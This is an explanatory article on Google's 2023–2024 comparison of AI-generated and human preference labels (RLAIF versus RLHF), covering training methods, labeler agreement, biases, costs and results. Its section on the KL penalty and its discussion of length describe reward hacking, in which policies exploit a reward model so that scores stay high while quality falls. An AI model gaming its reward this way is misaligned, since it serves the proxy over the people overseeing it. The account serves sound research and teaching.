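# Google's 2023 comparison of AI feedback with human feedback (RLAIF versus RLHF) and its critics

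## What did Google set out to test?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to write answers that people prefer. Annotators compare pairs of answers, a separate model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to write answers that the separate model scores highly. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses another language model instead of annotators to pick the better answer in each pair, but otherwise works the same way. Researchers at Google published a direct comparison of the two methods in September 2023 and expanded it over the following months. The final version, *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024), appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The same year, researchers from Stanford University and the Toyota Research Institute argued that the gains reported for AI feedback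 come mostly from weak baselines.

### How RLHF works

Google took its method largely from OpenAI's work on summarizing Reddit posts, described in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). The method starts with a model that has already learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from a very large body of text.

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect inputs with good answers and adjust the model to make each token of those answers more probable. The result is the SFT model, $\pi^{SFT}$, where $\pi(y|x)$ is the probability that a model writes answer $y$ to input $x$. Stiennon and colleagues saw two problems with stopping at this stage. Fine-tuning penalizes inventing a fact no more than choosing the wrong synonym, and it trains the model to imitate every example, including poor ones.

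So the second stage collects judgments. A model, often the SFT model itself, writes two answers to the same input, and an annotator marks one as better. This gives a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of triplets: an input $x$, the preferred answer $y_w$ and the rejected answer $y_l$. Developers then train a reward model $r_\phi$, a language model altered to return a single number for an answer instead of more text, by minimizing this loss:

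$$\mathrm{loss}(\phi) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\sigma(g_i), \qquad g_i = r_\phi(x_i,\,y_{w,i}) - r_\phi(x_i,\,y_{l,i})$$

$\phi$ stands for the parameters that training adjusts, $N$ for the number of triplets in the dataset, $g_i$ for the gap between the two scores in triplet $i$, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ for the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. $\sigma(g_i)$ is the reward model's estimate of the chance that the annotator preferred $y_w$. If both answers get the same score, the estimate is 50% and the pair adds 0.69 to the loss. A gap of 2 in favor of $y_w$ gives an estimate of 88% and a loss of 0.13, while a gap of 2 in favor of the other answer gives a loss of 2.13. The loss depends only on the gap, so the scores have no natural zero. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the summaries written by Reddit users averaged 0.

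The formula changes for AI labels because Google's AI labeler (the language model that writes the preference labels) gives the probability that each answer is better, whereas a person picks the better answer. If it puts 60% on the first answer, and $\Delta$ is the first answer's score minus the second's, the loss for that pair is $-0.6\log\sigma(\Delta)-0.4\log\sigma(-\Delta)$. The reward model minimizes this loss by scoring the first answer about 0.4 higher, so a label near 50% separates the scores only slightly. If the labeler puts 100% on the first answer, the formula is the same as for a human label.

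In the third stage the language model trains against these scores. At this point it goes by the name of policy, $\pi_\theta$, with $\theta$ for its own parameters. It starts as a copy of the SFT model, and training maximizes this objective:

$$J(\theta) = (1-\beta)\,R(\theta) - \beta\,D_{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi^{SFT}\big)$$

In the first term, $R(\theta)$ is the average score that the reward model $r_\phi$ gives to the policy's answers. The second term is a penalty based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, $D_{KL}$, which is zero when the policy behaves exactly like the SFT model and grows as the policy shifts probability towards answers that the SFT model would seldom write. $\beta$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two terms. Lee and colleagues chose 0.05, so one unit of divergence cancels out about 0.05 points of reward.

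The penalty is there because the reward model only approximates human preferences. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against one reward model, optimizing each more strongly than the last, and had people judge the summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries, but further optimization made them worse while the predicted scores stayed high. Eventually the reward model's scores ran opposite to people's preferences. This is usually called reward hacking. Google's policies may have shown a mild form of it, as their summaries often ended in stray periods or spaces, which the researchers removed with a program before any rater saw them.

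The model writes token by token but gets only one score for the whole answer. To train it, Google used REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm than the proximal policy optimization OpenAI had used. A second network, the value model, estimates from the text so far what score the answer will get. If the finished answer scores higher than the estimate, training makes its tokens more probable, and if it scores lower, less probable. To choose which saved version of each policy to keep, Lee and colleagues picked four with high rewards, had an off-the-shelf language model judge how often each one's answers beat the SFT model's, and read a dozen examples themselves. The language model's judgments therefore affected the RLHF policy too, though only at this last step.

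### Why look for a substitute for human labels?

Someone has to read both answers in every pair. To compare summaries, Stiennon and colleagues hired workers through the freelancing platform Upwork and two labeling companies. They gave the workers detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and kept checking their judgments against the researchers' own. Labelers spent thousands of hours on the training set. Because of the expense, the researchers could not run a control experiment in which people would have written an equivalent amount of high-quality example summaries to train a stronger supervised baseline.

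Lee and colleagues estimated that, at 2023 rates, OpenAI's GPT-4 could label a pair of summaries for about 6 cents, using two passes over the pair, each with 830 tokens of input and 61 tokens of written reasoning. A person working through Google Cloud's annotation service would cost 67 cents, assuming 304 words to read at 11 cents per 50 words. The estimates are rough because Lee and colleagues priced GPT-4 although Google's own PaLM 2 wrote the study's labels, and they left out the cost of training annotators and setting up a model to label. At these rates, labeling the 92,000 comparisons in their summarization dataset would cost about $62,000 by hand and $5,500 by machine.

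Google could afford either human or AI labels, and time was probably the tighter constraint. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave saving time as one of its reasons for using AI labels in *Constitutional AI* (2022), because a developer who changes the model's objectives does not have to collect new human labels first. Cost matters more to smaller groups, and Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* says that many researchers lack the resources to review even a subset of outputs.

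Human labels also had a problem that more spending would not obviously fix. According to Anthropic, crowdworkers often rewarded evasive replies to unethical requests. The company's earlier assistant, trained on human feedback, would refuse controversial questions, and after an objectionable question it could keep giving evasive answers for the rest of the conversation.

### What Anthropic had already done

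The term RLAIF comes from that same Anthropic paper, by Bai and colleagues. The "constitution" is a short list of written principles, and Anthropic used it in two phases. First a model wrote answers, then criticized and revised them, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the revisions. Then the fine-tuned model wrote new answers, a language model judged which were better, and the researchers used those judgments to train a reward model for reinforcement learning. The AI supplied only the harmlessness labels. Anthropic kept its human labels for helpfulness, so the reward model learned from both AI and human feedback.

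Lee and colleagues wrote that this work "did not directly compare the efficacy of human vs. AI feedback". That is mostly right, though Anthropic did ask crowdworkers to compare its constitutional models with models trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness, and it found the constitutional ones less harmful at a given level of helpfulness. But the models differed in more than the source of their labels. The constitutional models had gone through self-revision before reinforcement learning began, and their AI labeler worked from written principles, while the crowdworkers who supplied the human labels had followed their own sense of what is harmful. Either difference could have produced the result.

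Google's design was much closer to a controlled experiment. Both arms used the same starting policy, answer pairs, reward model size and reinforcement learning algorithm. One arm kept the original human labels on the pairs, and the other used new labels from an AI. The arms also differed in one other way. For summarization, the AI-label reward model started from the SFT model, while the human-label one started from the plain pretrained model because that made it more accurate on held-out human judgments. If this biased the comparison, it presumably favored human feedback.

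### The tasks, the data and the models

The study covered three tasks, all with public datasets of human preferences.

| Task | SFT model | Human-labeled pairs | What annotators looked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts | PaLM 2 XS, fine-tuned on Reddit summaries | 92,000 | The better summary |
| Helpful dialogue | PaLM 2 XS, instruction-tuned | Over 40,000 | The more informative and honest reply |
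| Harmless dialogue | PaLM 2 XS, instruction-tuned | Over 40,000 | The safer reply |

The Reddit material comes from OpenAI. Stiennon and colleagues began with about 3 million posts whose writers had added a "TL;DR", a one- or two-line summary. They kept only posts from forums that a general reader could follow, with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. This left 123,169 posts, and they held out about 5% for validation. Google used the posts as examples for fine-tuning and as inputs during reinforcement learning. The 92,000 comparisons are a separate set built on those posts. Stiennon and colleagues counted 64,832 when they released it, plus some evaluation data, which may explain the larger figure in Google's paper.

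Both dialogue datasets come from Anthropic. Each example is a conversation with two possible next replies from the assistant. Each set also has 2,000 test examples, which Lee and colleagues split into two parts for validation and one for the final test. They dropped a fourth dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, because neither human nor AI feedback improved meaningfully on the SFT model once they had corrected for the length of the answers. Dropping it is defensible, since a task on which neither method works cannot show which is better, but it means that preference training was already known to help on the three remaining tasks.

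All the models came from PaLM 2, Google's 2023 language model family. Lee and colleagues name the model sizes but give no parameter counts. The policy and reward models were Extra-Small (XS), and the standard AI labeler was Large (L), which they describe as much larger than the policy. The labeler was instruction-tuned, meaning trained to follow instructions in general, but had no reinforcement learning or training for the particular task. In some experiments they also used XS as the labeler. For the two dialogue tasks, they did no fine-tuning of their own and used the instruction-tuned XS as the SFT model, so the baseline there was a general-purpose model.

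### Three versions of one paper

The study changed a good deal between its first appearance and the conference. The first version of *RLAIF*, by Lee, Phatale and colleagues, was dated 1 September 2023 and tested only summarization. They wrote that other language tasks would need their own experiments. They mentioned using the labeler's judgment directly as the reward, but only as an alternative that would take more computing.

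The second version kept the title and addressed both points. It cites prices looked up on 28 September 2023, so it dates from then or later. In this version of *RLAIF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), with three more authors, added the two dialogue tasks, an AI labeler as small as the policy, and direct scoring (on summaries only). They claimed "comparable or superior performance to RLHF" in the abstract.

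For ICML in 2024, the researchers changed the title to *RLAIF vs. RLHF* and removed "or superior" from the abstract and the list of contributions. They also changed the closing claim of "human-level performance" to performance on par with using human feedback. The figures comparing human and AI feedback stayed the same, and the results section still opens with the statement that RLAIF does as well as RLHF "or better" on all three tasks. The new material was about direct scoring, which the researchers now also tried on helpful dialogue, using a labeler that was the same model as the policy before training.

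Some of the technical description also changed. In the first version, Lee and colleagues called their algorithm a modified Advantage Actor Critic and said they started both reward models from the SFT model. They later called it REINFORCE and reported different starting points for the two reward models. The summarization results are the same in every version, so they were probably correcting the description, not reporting new training runs.

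On a conference slide, Lee and colleagues summarized the project as asking whether RLAIF can replace RLHF, whether a model can use it to improve itself, and whether a language model can supply the reward during training. The first question depends on how closely a language model's choices can be made to match those of human annotators, how much the prompt matters, and whether the labeler's mistakes end up in the policy. The researchers measured every gain against the SFT model, but did not examine how much that model would have improved from better example answers alone.

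## How was a language model made to judge answers as people do?

Google's AI labeler had no training in comparing answers, so its prompt had to explain the task. Lee and colleagues tried up to eleven prompts per task and measured the labeler agreement, which is how often the labeler picked the same answer as the human annotator. They tested each prompt on 3,000 to 4,000 pairs of answers per task, sampled from the training data, and then labeled the full datasets with the best-scoring prompt.

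### What went into the prompt

The prompt began with a description of the task. If the researchers used worked examples, these came next, each with an input, two answers and the correct choice. The prompt then gave the input to be judged and its two answers, numbered 1 and 2. It ended with an incomplete line, such as "Preferred Summary=", so that the natural continuation was a single digit.

The researchers did not let the model write the digit. They read off the log-probabilities $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ that it gave to the tokens "1" and "2", and rescaled the two probabilities to add up to one:

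$$P_1 = \frac{e^{\ell_1}}{e^{\ell_1}+e^{\ell_2}}, \qquad P_2 = 1 - P_1$$

If the model gives "1" a probability of 45%, "2" a probability of 30% and other tokens 25%, the label is 60% for the first answer and 40% for the second. Lee and colleagues could have asked for a verdict in words or recorded only the winner, but this "soft label" also records how strongly the model preferred it.

Google's researchers wrote two kinds of preamble. The base version for summaries told the model that it was an expert rater and asked which summary was better. The detailed version defined a good summary at length, mostly in words from OpenAI's instructions to its own labelers. Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI had told the people who compared summaries to consider essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style, in descending order of importance. A separate guide covered scoring single summaries from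 1 to 7 on coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. Google's preamble starts with a definition from the comparison guide and then switches to the four scoring criteria, so the model, unlike the annotators, was not told to weigh concision and style. The annotators also had to write down what they took each summary to mean before they saw the post.

The preamble of the harmlessness prompt asks the model to pick the more harmful of two replies, but the prompt's last line is still "Preferred Response=". In the first worked example, the "preferred" reply is the one that explains how to embezzle money. Google must have reversed these labels before training on them.

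Some prompts also asked for chain-of-thought reasoning, in which the model writes out its reasons before it answers. The researchers first replaced the last line of the prompt with a request to discuss the summaries and explain which was better, and let the model write up to 512 tokens. They then combined the original prompt, the model's reasoning and the usual last line into a second prompt, and read off the probabilities of "1" and "2" as before.

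The labeler's reasoning was sometimes unsound. One Reddit user worried that his girlfriend, who had not started college yet, would meet someone else there. The labeler rejected one summary partly because it misread the summary as saying that she had graduated. When the prompt included a worked example, the labeler gave accurate reasons and made the same choice.

### Position bias

A language model's choice between two answers can depend on which comes first. To measure this, Lee and colleagues gave the labeler each pair of summaries in both orders and counted how often it chose the same position both times, and therefore a different summary. PaLM 2 L did so on 18% of pairs, the smaller PaLM 2 S on 21%, and the smallest model, XS, on 56%. Choosing at random would give 50%. When the models chose the same position twice, L chose the first 94% of the time, while S and XS chose the second 91%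 and 99% of the time.

To reduce position bias, Google ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results. Suppose answer A gets 0.35 when it comes first and 0.85 when it comes second. The labeler favored the second answer both times, but it favored A more strongly (0.85) than B (0.65), so A's averaged label is 0.60.

How much averaging corrects the bias depends on how the bias works. Suppose that being in second position adds a fixed bonus to a response's log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. In the example, A's log-odds are −0.62 in first position and 1.73 in second, so the bonus is about 1.18, half the difference. Without it, A would get 64%. Under this assumption, the averaged label is always on the correct side of 50% but too close to it. If the bonus were 5, the same pair would average 50.4%, and the reward model would learn almost nothing from it. Labeler agreement does not capture this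 loss. Lee and colleagues rounded every soft label to a plain pick before comparing it with the annotator's, so a label of 50.4% counted as much as one of 99%.

### Which prompts agreed best with people

All the figures here are for PaLM 2 L, after averaging both orders.

| Prompt | Summaries | Helpful dialogue | Harmless dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, no examples | 76.1% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Base, 1 example | 76.0% | 67.1% | 71.7% |
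| Base, 2 examples | 75.7% | 66.8% | 72.1% |
| Base with reasoning, no examples | 77.5% | 69.1% | 70.6% |
| Detailed, no examples | 77.4% | 67.6% | 70.1% |
| Detailed, 1 example | 76.2% | 67.6% | 71.5% |
| Detailed, 2 examples | 76.3% | 67.3% | 71.6% |
| Detailed, 8 examples | 69.8% | – | – |
| Detailed with reasoning, no examples | 78.0% | 67.8% | 70.1% |
| Detailed with reasoning, 1 example | 77.4% | 67.4% | 69.9% |
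| Detailed with reasoning, 2 examples | 76.8% | 67.4% | 69.2% |

The best prompts reached 78.0% for summaries, 69.1% for helpfulness and 72.1% for harmlessness, gains of 1.9, 1.3 and 2.7 points over the base prompt with no examples. Lee and colleagues give the harmlessness gain as 1.7 points in their text, which does not match their table, so one of the figures is probably a typo.

Most differences in the table are small. With 3,000 to 4,000 pairs, each percentage has a margin of error of about 1.5 points either way. Comparisons between prompts are more precise, since every prompt labeled the same pairs, but a gap of a few tenths of a point means little. The winning scores are also slightly too high, because the researchers used the same pairs to choose the winners and to calculate their scores. Small gains can still matter, since a 1.9-point difference between two sets of labels was enough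 for people to prefer the policy trained on the better set.

Asking the model for its reasoning was the most reliable way to improve its judgments of summaries. The detailed preamble also helped with summaries, perhaps because judging a summary is harder to explain than judging whether a reply is helpful.

Worked examples usually help language models with an unfamiliar task, but surprisingly they did not help with judging summaries. Two examples made little difference or lowered agreement slightly, and eight cut it from 77.4% to 69.8%. Lee and colleagues confirmed that the long prompts fit into the model's input. They also ran the one-example prompt ten times with a different random example each time, and the best run only matched the prompt with no examples. They suggest that the model already understood the task and the examples distracted it.

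Adding examples to the prompt improved the model's judgments only on the harmlessness task, and only when the prompt did not ask for reasoning. The prompt's wording may explain this. It asks for the more harmful reply but ends with "Preferred Response=", which is ambiguous, and two worked examples make clear what "preferred" means. Lee and colleagues do not discuss this explanation. If it is right, the gain came from clarifying one confusing prompt and has little to do with the task itself.

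The researchers also tried self-consistency, in which the model writes several lines of reasoning with some randomness and the resulting labels are averaged. Agreement fell every time. With 16 samples per order, it was 76.2% at the lowest level of randomness and 72.8% at the highest, compared with 78.0% for a single chain of reasoning without randomness. Four samples did about as well as 16. Agreement probably fell because randomness produces worse reasoning. At the highest setting, for example, the labeler credited the wrong summary with naming the infection that two kittens had.

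### Bigger labelers agreed more

The choice of model mattered far more than the prompt. PaLM 2 L agreed with annotators on 78.0% of pairs of summaries, S on 73.8% and XS on 62.7%, which is not very far above the 50% expected by chance. Google still trained one of its policies on labels from XS. A larger labeler may not be very expensive, since it needs to label each pair only once.

Position bias probably explains part of this gap. If a label, even after averaging, is no better than a coin toss whenever the labeler picked the same position in both orders, then XS must have agreed with annotators on about 79% of the other pairs, and L on about 84%. By this estimate, the smallest model judged fairly well when the order did not sway it, but the order swayed it most of the time. The estimate makes the small model look better than it is, because the pairs on which order changes its choice tend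 to be the difficult ones.

### Is 78% as good as a person?

Lee and colleagues thought 78% was a good result in absolute terms because people agreed on only 73–77% of pairs in OpenAI's dataset. OpenAI's hired labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues took both figures from pairs of summaries by a single model, because those were the pairs the researchers had labeled most.

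Google used easier pairs, keeping only those that OpenAI's annotators had rated 1, 2, 8 or 9 on a 9-point confidence scale, where the annotator was nearly sure. Stiennon and colleagues had set a similar cutoff for each of their labelers, at the level where they expected 80% of the labels to match the researchers' own. That 80% is a fairer benchmark for PaLM 2 L, and it puts the model slightly behind people instead of slightly ahead. Lee and colleagues do not report agreement on the unfiltered pairs, where it would presumably be lower.

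Noise in the human labels limits how high any labeler can score. OpenAI's labelers agreed with each other on 72% of the training pairs they shared. If each had the same independent chance $p$ of picking the truly better summary, then $p^2+(1-p)^2=0.72$, and $p$ is about 83%. A labeler that always picked the better summary would match a single annotator only 83% of the time. This simple model also predicts that the majority vote of three labelers would match a researcher's choice 78% of the time, and Stiennon and colleagues measured 77%. The ceiling must be higher on pairs where annotators were confident, so the AI labeler's score of 78% left room for improvement.

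For dialogue, Lee and colleagues offer no human figure to set beside 69.1% and 72.1%.

### What does a label cost?

Google estimated that an AI label costs 6 cents and a human one 67 cents, which makes the AI label almost twelve times cheaper. But Lee and colleagues counted only two of the four passes that the chain-of-thought prompt needs for each pair of answers. The model judges each pair in both orders, and each order takes one pass to write the reasoning and another to read off the probabilities. Each missing pass rereads the prompt and the reasoning, which would raise the cost of a label to about 11 cents at GPT-4's prices of the time and make it only about six times cheaper than a human one. A company that runs its own model, as Google did, can avoid most of the extra cost by keeping the first pass in memory.

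Google's figure for the cost of human annotation may also be too low. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) budgeted two to three minutes per judgment at $25 an hour, or 83 cents to $1.25 each, and their annotators would have scored only one answer at a time. At that wage, Google's 67 cents pays for about a minute and a half to read a post and two summaries and choose between them.

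The price of AI labels has since fallen much further. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) lists the prices of 21 models in April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 cost $2.50 per million input tokens, against $30 for GPT-4 in 2023. At GPT-5.4's price, the four passes, which total about 3,400 input tokens, cost less than a cent. The reasoning would add at most a third of a cent, even if output cost ten times as much as input. For most developers, the quality of the labels is now a bigger question than their price.

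### How well do newer models judge?

In March and April 2026, Norman and colleagues tested the same 21 models as judges. One of their benchmarks, MT-Bench, has 2,391 pairs of answers with verdicts from human experts. Excluding pairs the experts called a tie, the models picked the experts' choice 79–85% of the time. GPT-4 had already reached 80–85% when the benchmark appeared in 2023, and people agreed with each other 81–82% of the time, according to Yang and colleagues. Three successive OpenAI models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, scored 83.2%, 83.0% and 83.6%.

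JudgeBench has 350 items from mathematics, coding and other fields, each with one objectively correct answer. The same three OpenAI models scored 66.7%, 75.1% and 81.2% on it, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 96%. Language models have become much better at telling a right answer from a wrong one, but their agreement with people's preferences has hardly changed. That agreement may have little room to rise if people themselves differ on almost a fifth of the pairs.

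Norman and colleagues argue that percentages like these flatter the judges, and prefer Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. If chance agreement in Google's study is 50%, its 78.0% agreement becomes a kappa of 0.56, its 69.1% for helpfulness becomes 0.38, and the smallest labeler's 62.7% becomes 0.25. On MT-Bench, the 2026 judges have kappas from 0.38 to 0.51, which Norman and colleagues take as evidence that raw agreement overstates a judge's ability. But chance alone cannot explain such low values. Norman and colleagues put chance agreement on MT-Bench at about a third, which would turn 85% into 0.78. The more likely reason is that they left ties out of the percentages but kept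 them in kappa, so a judge's kappa falls when it picks a winner and the experts saw a tie.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests judges on correctness instead of preferences, because human preferences are subjective. Each item has one right answer among four, so guessing gets 25%. Among general-purpose models prompted to act as judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.5% and Claude Opus 4 scored 76.5%. A reward model built on Llama 3.1, with only 8 billion parameters, had the top score of 84.1%. The hardest part was checking whether an answer obeyed a precise instruction, such as avoiding a certain letter, and Claude Opus 4 was right on 42% of these items.

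Norman and colleagues used a single prompt throughout and switched off built-in reasoning in the models that have it, so their figures do not show whether a model should reason before judging, as Google's did.

### Which biases remain?

Position bias has shrunk in many of the largest models but has not disappeared. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 chose each position almost exactly half the time, while GPT-5.4 deviated from an even split by 8 points and Alibaba's small Qwen 3 8B by 19. They also used Google's measure, the share of pairs on which the verdict changes when the two answers swap places. Among the 16 judges tested this way, the median was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on the harder JudgeBench, close to PaLM 2 L's 18% on summaries. Asking the same question again does not reveal this bias. Qwen 3 8B gave nearly identical verdicts when the researchers repeated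 the test, because it was consistently biased.

A model's position bias can also vary greatly with the material. Claude Haiku 4.5 was only 4 points off an even split on MT-Bench. On SummEval, a benchmark of summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) reports that Haiku consistently chose by position on 795 pairs, picking the second summary in 794 of them. DeepSeek V4 Flash was close to neutral on the same summaries. A developer who copies Google's method therefore still needs to run each pair in both orders, however neutral the model was on other material.

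Length bias is harder to assess. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that earlier studies found judges favor long answers. Norman and colleagues found almost no relationship between length and verdict in any of their 21 judges, with correlations of 0.01 or less, but they warn that this holds for one prompt and one benchmark. The result is also suspicious because, if longer answers are somewhat better on average, even a fair judge should choose them more often, and 21 different models would be unlikely to all show almost no correlation. Google measured only position bias in its labeler, so nobody knows how much PaLM 2 favored longer answers.

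Finally, a judge may favor its own writing. Yang and colleagues had 20 models answer the same 100 questions, then asked each one to compare its own answers with others of equal quality. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were within a quarter of a point on a 10-point scale. The researchers showed each pair in both orders and counted how often a model chose its own answer both times. They then subtracted a baseline, which was how often the model chose an arbitrarily designated answer both times when neither was its own. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer 74% of the time against a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own 19% of the time against a baseline of 42%. Stronger models were no less biased than weaker ones. Eight models favored their own answers, nine favored other models' answers, and three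 showed no clear bias.

A model may favor its own answers mostly because it prefers their style, not because it recognizes them as its own. The baseline corrects for how often a model reaches a firm verdict, but not for this preference. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) cites evidence from Wataoka and colleagues that judges favor text they find predictable, whoever wrote it, and a model's own text is usually predictable to it. The pairs PaLM 2 L labeled for Google came from OpenAI and Anthropic, so it was not judging its own answers. It could still have favored answers that read like its own, and Lee and colleagues did not check for that.

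## Did people prefer the models trained on AI labels?

Google next trained two policies for each task, one on the AI labels and one on the human labels, and had people judge the answers. People preferred both policies to the SFT model. On summaries and helpful dialogue they had no clear preference between the two, but on harmless dialogue they judged the policy trained on AI labels safer.

### Training and rating

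Both policies for a task trained with the same settings. In REINFORCE, the value model's forecast of the score serves as a baseline, so the policy learns from answers that turn out better or worse than expected. For an answer of $T$ tokens, the loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\pi_\theta(a_t\,|\,x_t)\,(r - V_t)$$

$a_t$ is the token at step $t$, $x_t$ is the input plus everything written so far, $r$ is the reward model's score for the finished answer, and $V_t$ is the value model's prediction of that score at step $t$. If the value model predicts 1.0 halfway through a summary and the finished summary scores 1.5, training raises the probability of the next token with a weight of 0.5.

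Lee and colleagues trained the policies for eight epochs (passes through the training inputs). The policies wrote their answers with a lot of randomness, to try different wordings. If a policy wrote one summary per post in each epoch, it wrote about 940,000 summaries.

For the final test, Google used inputs that none of the models had trained on. Raters saw an input with answers from several models, such as the SFT, RLHF and RLAIF models, and ranked the answers from best to worst without ties. A model's win rate against another is the share of rankings that place it higher. Three people rated each of the roughly 2,000 sets of answers across all the experiments.

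To see how far the raters agreed, Google's researchers calculated Kendall's coefficient of concordance:

$$W = \frac{12\,S}{m^2(n^3-n)}$$

For $m$ raters who rank $n$ answers, $S$ measures how far apart the answers' total ranks are, as the sum of their squared distances from the average total. $W$ is 1 if everyone gives the same ranking. With three raters and three answers, $W$ is 0.78 when two raters agree and the third swaps two neighboring answers, and it averages 0.33 when everyone ranks at random. Google's rating sessions scored between 0.6 and 0.7, so the raters agreed far more than they would by chance but often disagreed about part of the order.

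For harmless dialogue, raters marked each reply on its own as harmless or harmful instead of ranking the replies, because many were equally safe and hard to rank.

### The results

The last column gives the same results after a correction for the length of the answers.

| Task | Comparison | As rated | Length-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | RLAIF against SFT | 71% | 59% |
| Summaries | RLHF against SFT | 73% | 61% |
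| Summaries | RLAIF against RLHF | 50% | 47% |
| Helpful dialogue | RLAIF against SFT | 63% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue | RLHF against SFT | 64% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue | RLAIF against RLHF | 52% | 50% |
| Harmless dialogue | SFT, harmless rate | 64% | 64% |
| Harmless dialogue | RLHF, harmless rate | 76% | 78% |
| Harmless dialogue | RLAIF, harmless rate | 88% | 91% |

On the first two tasks, the difference between RLAIF and RLHF was not statistically significant, whether the researchers compared each policy with the SFT model or compared the two directly. This is surprising because the reward models trained on AI labels were worse at predicting human choices. On harmless dialogue, RLAIF's 12-point lead over RLHF was significant.

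Raters also compared the summaries with the ones Reddit users had written for their own posts, and preferred RLAIF's 79% of the time and RLHF's 80%. Both figures are higher than the win rates against the SFT model, so the SFT model probably wrote better summaries than the Reddit users it had learned from. All these win rates depend on how good the SFT model was, and Google did not try a stronger baseline trained on the larger model's answers.

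### How much of the gain was length?

Reinforcement learning lengthened the summaries from an average of 132 characters with the SFT model to 161 with RLHF and 164 with RLAIF. People often judge longer answers to be better, so some of the wins may have come from length alone.

Lee and colleagues adapted a correction that Stiennon and colleagues had used at OpenAI. For each pair of policies, they fitted a logistic regression, which here predicts the chance that policy A's answer wins from the ratio $\rho$ of its length to policy B's:

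$$P(\text{A wins}) = \sigma(a + b\rho)$$

The ratings determine the numbers $a$ and $b$. The length-corrected win rate is the prediction for $\rho = 1$, where both answers are equally long. RLAIF's summaries were about 1.24 times as long as the SFT model's. If the win rate is 71% at that ratio and 59% at a ratio of 1, then $b$ is about 2.2, and making a summary 10% longer raises its chance of winning by about 5 points. The estimate is rough because it treats every pair as having the average ratio.

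The researchers estimated what each policy's harmless rate would be if its replies were as long as the SFT model's average reply. The rates rose slightly, perhaps because longer replies have more room for harmful content.

On summaries, the correction removes more than half of the advantage over the SFT model. RLAIF's lead over an even split shrinks from 21 points to 9, and RLHF's from 23 to 11. On helpful dialogue, the correction removes only 2 or 3 points.

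The length correction may remove too much, because a summary that covers more of the post usually needs more words, and the regression counts the whole benefit of those words as bias. The correction also depends on the curve having the right shape. Lee and colleagues acknowledge the method is imperfect and say it would be more principled to train all the policies to write summaries of similar length, which they did not do.

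A bigger worry is that the two policies may have tied because both learned the same shortcut, writing longer summaries. Singhal (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, studied RLHF in three settings and found that the gains in reward came largely from longer answers. Rewarding length alone reproduced most of the improvement over the SFT models. Singhal traced the problem mainly to the reward models, which easily pick up a bias towards length from preference data. Google trained its two reward models on the same pairs of answers, and the resulting policies write summaries that differ in average length by 3 characters. If both policies had learned mostly to write more, raters would have found them about equally good whatever the quality of the labels.

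Length doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, since the RLAIF and RLHF policies both still beat the SFT model at equal length. But it may be most of the explanation on Stanford Human Preferences, the dataset that Google dropped, where neither policy had a meaningful advantage over the SFT model once length was corrected for.

### What the summaries looked like

Google's researchers also read the summaries to see whether the two policies made the same mistakes. Many of the RLAIF and RLHF summaries were nearly the same, but where they differed, the RLHF policy sometimes made up details. One Reddit user had written about anxiety and a suspected heart problem, and the RLHF summary added that the writer was 20 years old, which the post neither stated nor implied. In another RLHF summary, a student who had slept through a class called himself lazy, which was also made up. The RLAIF summaries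 of these two posts didn't include the invented details.

RLAIF's summaries, by contrast, were sometimes less fluent. They ran sentences together, and several ended with "How do I get over this?" although the writer had not asked that. Because that question was made up, RLAIF also had some of RLHF's problem with invented details.

The example that Lee and colleagues chose to illustrate the two policies shows the same thing. A Reddit user had bought a used computer for 5,000 kr and a monitor for about 2,000 kr without telling their mother, who wanted the computer returned. The RLHF summary gets both prices right but leaves out that the mother didn't know. The RLAIF summary includes this but wrongly gives the price of the computer as 7,000 kr. The researchers printed that price in bold as one of the important details the SFT summary missed.

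To check their impressions, Lee and colleagues had annotators rank RLHF and RLAIF summaries of 70 posts for accuracy, coverage and coherence, without knowing which policy had written which. The scores did not differ significantly. But with 70 posts, the comparison could detect only a large difference. A win rate measured on 70 pairs has a margin of error of about 12 points, and if one policy invented details in 10% of its summaries and the other in 5%, the annotators would have seen about seven such summaries from the first and three or four from the second. Lee and colleagues left a more systematic comparison to later work.

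### Does a tie mean the methods are equal?

A difference that is not statistically significant could still be real. With 500 comparisons, a measured win rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 4 points either way, so the true figure could be 46% or 54%. Narrowing the margin to 2 points takes about 2,400 comparisons. Google's researchers did not run the usual test for whether two methods are equal, which is to decide beforehand how large a gap still counts as a tie and then show that the whole range of likely values falls within it.

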